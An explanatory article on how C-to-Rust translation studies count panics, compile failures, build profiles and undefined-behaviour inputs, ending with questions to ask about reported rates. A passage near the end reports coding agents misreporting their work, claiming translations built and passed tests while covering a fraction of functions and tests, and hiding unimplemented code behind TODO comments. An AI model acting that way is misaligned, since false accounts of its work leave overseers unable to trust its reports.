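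The third cause, latent unsafe preservation, is the serious one. A C program copies a large buffer into a 50-byte buffer, and the Rust translation does the same through raw pointers in unsafe code. The translation writes past the end of the smaller buffer but still exits normally.

AddressSanitizer results give some idea of how common this is. Among programs with memory-safety flaws, AddressSanitizer found errors in 2,283 more c2rust translations and 1,270 more GPT-4 translations than Rust's own checks did, or about 33% and 28%, respectively, of the translations in this category that compiled. For security, these figures are more useful than 56.4% and 62.4% because each case is a memory error in a Rust program that runs.

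### Panics as failed translations

The SafeTrans system translates a C program with a language model and then repairs the result. Farrukh and colleagues tested it with six models on 2,653 C programs, mostly short solutions to programming-contest problems, for a total of 15,918 translations. The tests cover about 87% of the lines on average. A translation succeeds only if it compiles and passes every test, so a panic during any test counts as a failure.

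If the Rust code doesn't compile, SafeTrans sends the compiler's messages back to the model, up to five times. For the eight most frequent errors, it then adds an explanation and examples of correct code. Programs that compile but fail a test get further attempts. With all these repairs, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 54% to 80%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 49% to 79%.

Counting panics as failures is mostly fair here. Contest tests normally contain valid input, so a panic probably means the Rust program stopped when it shouldn't have, although Farrukh and colleagues didn't run the C programs with sanitizers to confirm this. SafeTrans also repairs each program against the same tests used to score it, which is a bigger concern because the 80% success rate would probably be lower on new inputs.

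The success rate also leaves out most of what Wu and colleagues were looking for. Farrukh and colleagues ran the model checker ESBMC on the C sources and found 10,375 potential flaws, with at least one in about 70% of the programs. Most were buffer overflows (3,258), array accesses out of bounds (2,951) and arithmetic overflows (2,859). A model checker looks for any input that triggers a flaw, including inputs that a contest's rules exclude. A translation can therefore pass every test while its behavior on those inputs remains unknown.

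### How a release build changes the count

The two ways of counting conflict over arithmetic overflow. Only 0.15% of the correct SafeTrans translations use functions such as `checked_add`, which let the program handle an overflow. In the rest, the build profile determines what happens when ordinary arithmetic overflows. A translation that uses a wider integer type may not need these functions, so the share that handles overflow well is probably higher than 0.15%.

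For `mean` with [2147483647, 1], a dev build panics, while a default release build of the same code returns a wrapped result and exits with status 0. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, the run changes from a detection to a silent vulnerability. Under the SafeTrans rule, it may change from a failure to a pass, because the compiled C program usually returns the same number.

Wu and colleagues used debug builds, so their rates are probably too high for programs that ship with default release settings. In their category of numeric flaws, 1,680 of c2rust's translations and 2,007 of GPT-4's stopped at run time. If none of these stopped in a release build, c2rust's published rate would fall from 56.4% to 49.7% and GPT-4's from 62.4% to 54.4%. The real drop would be smaller, since division by zero panics in every build.

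The profile mattered far less in Hassnain's re-test, described earlier, because Hassnain left out UB inputs and signed overflow happens only on those.

### Converting one rate into another

The published counts allow a partial conversion of Wu and colleagues' headline figure:

| Rule applied to the 25,183 programs | c2rust | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| As published: failed to compile or stopped | 56.4% | 62.4% |
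| Stopped at run time, as a share of all programs | 19.4% | 15.1% |
| Stopped at run time, as a share of those that compiled | 30.8% | 28.7% |
| Highest possible success rate under the SafeTrans rule | 43.6% | 37.6% |

GPT-4 leads only in the first row. Once a compile failure no longer counts as a success, c2rust comes out ahead on every measure.

The last row is the share of programs that ran silently. It is an upper bound on the share that ran correctly, because Wu and colleagues didn't check whether those programs printed the right output. It also counts programs with unnoticed memory errors in c2rust's favor, so it is no reason to prefer c2rust. The conversion does show that the published ranking depends entirely on the compile failures.

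Converting SafeTrans's results to Wu and colleagues' measure is harder because the SafeTrans tests don't target the flaws in each program, but the compile failures can be converted. At first, 558 of GPT-4o's 2,653 translations didn't compile, so Wu and colleagues' rule would count vulnerabilities as caught in 21% of the programs before any of them ran. SafeTrans then got 522 of the 558 to compile. After all repairs, this part of the "security" score would have fallen below 2%, even though the translator had become much better.

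### Panics in translations written by people

Li and colleagues asked students in a computer security course, who had little experience of Rust, to translate C programs into Rust without unsafe code. Each student had 20 days for one of eight programs, which were between 322 and 536 lines long, and could use any tools, including language models. Of the 33 students who agreed to take part, 31 produced translations that compiled.

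The students wrote their own tests, which mostly covered more than 85% of the C code, and most reported that their translations passed. Li and colleagues then ran the fuzzer AFL++ on each C program for an hour and compared each translation with its C program on up to 300 of the resulting inputs. None of the 31 translations matched on every input, and 27 differed on more than half.

That sounds terrible, but the figure combines three things:

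- **Encoding errors**, where Rust's text functions reject input that isn't valid UTF-8, or format it differently.
- **Safety aborts**, where a check on an array index or a missing value stops the program.
- **Logical differences**, where both programs finish normally but give different output.

Li and colleagues chart this split for each translation but give no overall share for panics. Safety aborts were most frequent for two libraries, the compressor shoco and a URL parser. Both contained known vulnerabilities, and the researchers credit the students with eliminating them, in some cases because the Rust version now stops at run time. So in this paper too, a panic can count as evidence of better security in one part and as a behavioral difference in another.

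Li and colleagues didn't use sanitizers to separate out inputs that trigger undefined behavior in the C programs. They say some differences are to be expected because of this behavior, but without that separation, a safety abort in their chart could be either permitted or wrong.

Seven of the eight programs had at least one translation described as "panic-free", but their definition of the term doesn't count aborts caused by encoding errors. Hassnain counts a panic on invalid UTF-8 as a fault when the C program handles the input. That rule is better for a tool that has to process arbitrary file names.

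The closest figure to an overall share comes from Hassnain, who excluded inputs with undefined behavior and found 160 faults in the output of 11 translators. Of these, 30 (about 19%) were crashes. This figure counts distinct faults rather than failing inputs, and the translators were machines, so it can't supply the share missing from the students' results. It does suggest that most faults on defined inputs are wrong answers, which a study that checks only for panics would miss.

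Li and colleagues also fuzzed the `test` command from uutils, which experienced Rust developers maintain and which passes the whole GNU test suite for that command. It differed from the GNU version on 50.6% of 300 inputs, with no safety aborts or encoding errors. Only 2.3% of the inputs gave a different return code, which is the only difference that matters to a shell script that checks nothing else. Another 21.3% gave an error message with a different meaning.

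### Newer results

All these models are old. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024. Current models make far fewer mistakes on programs of this size. Kim and colleagues examined 519 short translations by gpt-6-sol and confirmed only three real errors.

Results on larger programs have improved too. In *ORBIT*, Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to SafeTrans in which coding agents translate a project function by function. They tested it on 24 programs from CRUST-Bench, nearly all with more than 1,000 lines. With the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder, all 24 translations compiled and 22 passed their tests.

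The same paper warns about such rates. Without ORBIT's supervision, a coding agent reported that its translations built and passed their tests, but the translations covered only 64.4% of the functions and 3.0% of the test cases. Some agents also replaced the `unimplemented!()` macro with a TODO comment, so ORBIT now searches each function for both.

*Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes six of the students' eight programs. Translations produced by its adversarial search system, ACToR, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 98.2% of the validation tests. Translations by the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 without the adversarial search passed 94.7%.

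ACToR may have done much better than the students, but its 98.2% is not directly comparable with their results because the inputs were different. ACToR's score comes from at least 60 handwritten tests per program, whereas the students' translations were run on inputs from a fuzzer, after mostly passing the tests the students had written themselves.

ACToR's definition of a correct translation is closer to refinement than the definitions in the older studies. It requires the two programs to agree on every input that doesn't make the C program violate memory safety. Signed overflow is undefined behavior but doesn't violate memory safety, so the programs must still agree on inputs that cause it. Taken literally, the definition would count variant A's panic on [2147483647, 1] as an error.

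### Questions to ask about a reported rate

1. **Which inputs did the tests use, and had the translator seen them?** Of the 34 translation systems in Hassnain's survey, only six report results on inputs that their repair loop never used. In the re-test, the systems' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations. For 81 of them, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that reveals the fault.
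2. **What does the rate leave out?** Look for translations that didn't compile, functions that nobody translated and tests that never ran. Then recompute the rate with all of them in the denominator.
3. **Which build profile did the researchers use?** If UB inputs count, find out whether overflow checks were on. A rate from a debug build doesn't carry over to a release build with default settings.
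4. **What does a stop count as?** It may be a success, a failure or a difference, and the answer may not be the same for a panic, a crash, an encoding error and a timeout. If the paper reports these separately, move each one to the column where it belongs for your purpose.
5. **Did anyone separate the UB inputs, and how?** Sanitizers are good evidence. A C program that merely ran without crashing is not. If nobody separated them, a count of panics mixes wrong stops with permitted ones, and no arithmetic on the published figures can pull them apart.
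6. **What did the comparison include?** Two programs can agree on the return code and differ in their output, or the reverse.

A study can answer all six questions in a few lines when it reports a rate. For variant A in the invented run, the report could read: "1,000 inputs, none seen by the translator; dev build, overflow checks on; output, exit status and signals compared. Sanitizers found UB on 100 inputs. Matched C on 900 of 900 defined inputs. Panicked on 100 of 100 UB inputs." For variant B, the report would list 700 matches and 200 wrong stops on the defined inputs, but its last sentence would be the same. A detection rate like Wu and colleagues' would have covered only the result in that last sentence.
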